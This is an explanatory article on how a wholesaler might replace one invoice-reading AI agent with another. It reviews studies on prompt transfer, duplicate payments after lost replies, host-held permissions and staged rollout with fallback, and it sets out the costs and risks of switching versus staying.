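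The adapted prompts came from PromptBridge, Wang and colleagues' method for translating prompts. It tunes prompts for both models on practice tasks, has GPT-5 describe how the two sets differ, and uses that description to rewrite other prompts. The translated prompts usually helped, but not always. When the researchers switched the planning agent in a system of four cooperating agents to a Llama model, the system scored 92.1% with the old prompt and 87.2% with the translated one. When a rival tool tuned a prompt for o4-mini, the model's MBPP score fell from 79.1% to 16.0%. The wholesaler therefore has to test a rewritten prompt as carefully as it would test a new agent.

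Other studies found smaller losses. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and gave it to the other ten. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower than with the receiving model's ordinary prompt, so the improvements usually didn't carry over. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers shortened prompts as far as they could while keeping them working on one model. Most of the shortened prompts also worked on the other five models, but one model's prompt, at one setting, worked on none of the others.

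According to *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, instructions about meaning carry over reliably from one model to another, while rules about output format need adapting. The instruction "The total includes tax" should therefore work with B, but the wholesaler should check that B's dates and field names still fit the accounting software.

Rules of conduct seem to carry over fairly well from one model to another. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models followed an agent's rules 93.8% to 97.1% of the time, and replacing one model with another changed the rate by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. But a small average change could hide a serious lapse on one rule, such as the ban on paying unknown accounts.

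### Payments that may already have gone out

A switch can also go wrong when both agents make no reading errors. Suppose A tells the bank to pay an invoice and the connection drops before the bank replies. The wholesaler then switches to B, which finds no record of payment and pays the invoice again.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of failure in 2,400 trials, using scripted requests, simulated suppliers and no language model. In three of the faults they tested, the supplier carried out the action but its reply was lost, garbled or missing the required evidence. A policy of trying the next supplier after any error reported success in all 50 trials of each of these faults, but the researchers' separate ledger showed that two suppliers had carried out the same action every time.

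Their own tool is more cautious. It tries another supplier only after a definite refusal, and this worked in all 50 trials. If the first supplier might have acted, the tool records the outcome as unknown and stops there. It never caused a duplicate at a second supplier. But when a supplier timed out before doing anything, the tool completed none of the 50 requests, while the retry policy completed all of them safely. A timeout looks the same whether or not the supplier acted, so no rule based on the timeout alone can avoid both duplicates and unfinished requests.

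A simpler program with the same cautious rules, built from standard parts, gave identical results, so the benefit comes from the rules rather than this particular tool. Because the faults were deliberate, the trials don't show how often replies get lost in practice.

Waghmare and Sufi also shut the program down in the middle of a request and restarted it with a different supplier as first choice. Duplicates occurred in 25 of the 60 runs. In 20 of these, the program had kept its notes only in memory, so after the restart it had no record of the original supplier and went to the new one. In the other five, it had saved its notes and returned to the original supplier, but that supplier didn't recognise the repeated request. None of the 15 runs with both saved notes and a supplier that recognised repeats had a duplicate. The wholesaler needs both safeguards before it changes agents.

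### Six conditions for a replacement

Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes that the organisation, and not the agent, should hold the permissions and the record of what has happened. The agent suggests an action, and a system under the organisation's control, called the host, decides whether to carry it out. A new agent can then take over without losing control of the work if six conditions hold:

1. Each operation means the same as before.
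2. The new agent doesn't silently gain wider authority or share data with new recipients.
3. Approved actions keep their identifiers, and nobody can reuse a permission that has already been spent.
4. The host can still tell who or what approved an action, under which policy and for how long.
5. An unknown outcome stays unknown until evidence settles it.
6. Pending work, blocks and history carry over, and the old agent can't start anything new.

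Majid gives the example of a purchase order. A manager approves the order, the host sends it, and the connection fails before any result arrives. The company changes agents, and the new one proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. The host blocks this second order because the outcome of the first is still unknown. The host then queries the purchasing system, finds the first order and drops the second. A simple check for repeated requests would have missed the duplicate because its identifier was new.

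Majid's proposal is still only a design, with 13 proposed tests but no reported implementation or measurements. Its safety arguments are sketches that depend on three assumptions: every action passes through the host, nobody can secretly alter the host's records, and the records survive a crash. The first assumption fails if agent B has its own password for the bank. The six conditions also concern control, not the quality of B's work, so B could meet them all and still misread a third of the invoices.

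### A new version starts without the old one's authority

Chang (2026), in *TRW*, describes a related safeguard tested in a simulation of flood rescues. A system predicts which routes are open and decides whether to send rescue boats. When a new version of the predictor replaces the old one partway through a mission, a guard stops the system from authorising high-stakes actions until the new version has passed its checks.

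Without the guard, the system relied on an outdated or unchecked version for an average of 3.69 high-stakes clearances per mission. With the guard, it gave no such clearances across 80 simulated missions and held or escalated the same number of decisions instead. Mission completion fell from 100% to 95%, and the average number of people rescued fell from 3.45 to 3.28. Both drops were statistically significant when tested individually, but not after Chang corrected for multiple comparisons. The guard may therefore reduce completions and rescues, but this isn't established.

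Chang counted a clearance as unsafe if it relied on an unchecked version, and the guard blocks exactly those clearances. The fall to zero therefore shows only that the software enforced its rule, not that the blocked rescues would have gone wrong. Still, the rule is sensible for the wholesaler. Even if A may send small payments without a clerk, B should start without that permission.

### How to switch in stages

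The first stage is to test both agents on invoices that were collected after handwriting became common and that neither seller has seen. Each agent should have instructions tuned for it on a separate set of invoices. This test can show whether B reads the new mix better, but not whether B can handle the volume on a busy day or whether its output will work in the accounting software.

The next step is a shadow test, in which B reads live invoices alongside A. To compare the agents, clerks need to check only the invoices on which A and B disagree. If the agents' errors are unrelated, detecting B's three-point lead with 80% power takes about 1,700 invoices, roughly five days' worth. The agents would disagree on fewer than 400 of these, which the clerks could check in under 20 hours.

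Checking only the disagreements leaves B's accuracy unknown, since both agents may have made the same mistake on the other invoices. To estimate B's accuracy, clerks also have to check a random sample of the invoices on which the agents agree. A shadow test also sends every supplier's bank details to a second company, which Majid treats as needing separate approval. Since B's output has no effect during the test, the test can't reveal double payments or how clerks will behave when they rely on B. Waghmare and Sufi add that the test doesn't establish how long the real changeover will take.

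After that, B can process a random 5% of the real invoices, or 500 a month. If it were only 80% accurate, it would get 100 of them wrong each month, compared with 2,000 after a full switch. Each invoice should stay with one agent from arrival to payment, so that the two never pay the same one. But 500 invoices are too few to rule out rare, serious errors. Even if none of them led to a payment to the wrong account, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, and the trial wouldn't show how well B would handle 20 times as much work.

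The wholesaler also needs to be able to return to A. It should keep A's contract, instructions and connections working for a few months, and move some invoices back to A as a rehearsal. A successful rehearsal shows only that switching back worked that day. A's seller may update the agent later, so the wholesaler would need to test A again before returning the work to it. Switching back doesn't recover money that B has sent to the wrong account, and the wholesaler must hand over to A any payments whose outcomes are unknown, as in the switch to B.

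Finally, the wholesaler needs a margin, or it may keep switching back and forth as the share of handwriting moves around 20%. A switch pays for itself if

N × d × c × T > S

where N is the number of invoices a month, d is the new agent's lead in accuracy, c is the cost of a faulty invoice, T is the number of months the lead is likely to last, and S is the cost of switching. Suppose a switch takes 40 hours of staff time and a faulty invoice takes three minutes to redo. At 22% handwriting, B's lead of 0.3 points saves 1.5 hours a month, so the switch takes more than two years to pay off. At 40% it saves 15 hours a month and pays off in under three months.

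The wholesaler might therefore move to B when the handwritten share passes 30%, and return to A only if it falls below 10%. At either threshold, the better agent leads by 1.5 points, and the savings make up for the switch in a little over five months. This margin limits needless switching, but it can't correct a bad estimate of B's accuracy. The three-minute figure also excludes errors that nobody notices, and a single large payment to the wrong account could outweigh years of savings.

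### The risk of staying

Delaying a switch can also do harm. If B really is three points better, the wholesaler ends up with 300 extra faulty invoices for every month it spends testing. A company that never prepares to switch may be unable to do so when its provider raises prices or closes down.

Banks report this problem with outsourcing in general. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, collects data on their outsourcing. Its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions that banks outsourced to external providers were difficult or impossible to move to another provider at the end of 2023, up from 80% a year earlier. Of these, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house.

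Most of the 82% was rated difficult rather than impossible. The ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025), a set of slides, gives 73.7% as difficult, up from 67.2%, and 8.6% as impossible, down from 12.5%. The banks made these judgements themselves, and the slides also describe the 82% as a share of spending, so large contracts may count for more. The figures cover everything from cloud computing to cash handling, so they are weak evidence about AI agents in particular. An invoice reader with a standard connection may be much easier to replace than a bank's payment system.

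The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires banks to have exit strategies for important technology suppliers, including alternative solutions and transition plans. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, says that banks must also test these plans and review them regularly. An untested plan may leave out something basic, such as who holds the password to the supplier list.

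The wholesaler can do the same on a small scale. Once a quarter, it could give B a few hundred recent invoices and let B handle a day's work, with clerks approving every payment. This would keep the evidence about B up to date and show the staff what a switch involves.

If A fails badly before B is ready, the wholesaler could have clerks read the 4,000 handwritten invoices while A continues with the typed ones. At three minutes per invoice, this would take the clerks 200 hours a month. That is expensive, but it stops A's errors on handwriting immediately and leaves time to finish testing B.
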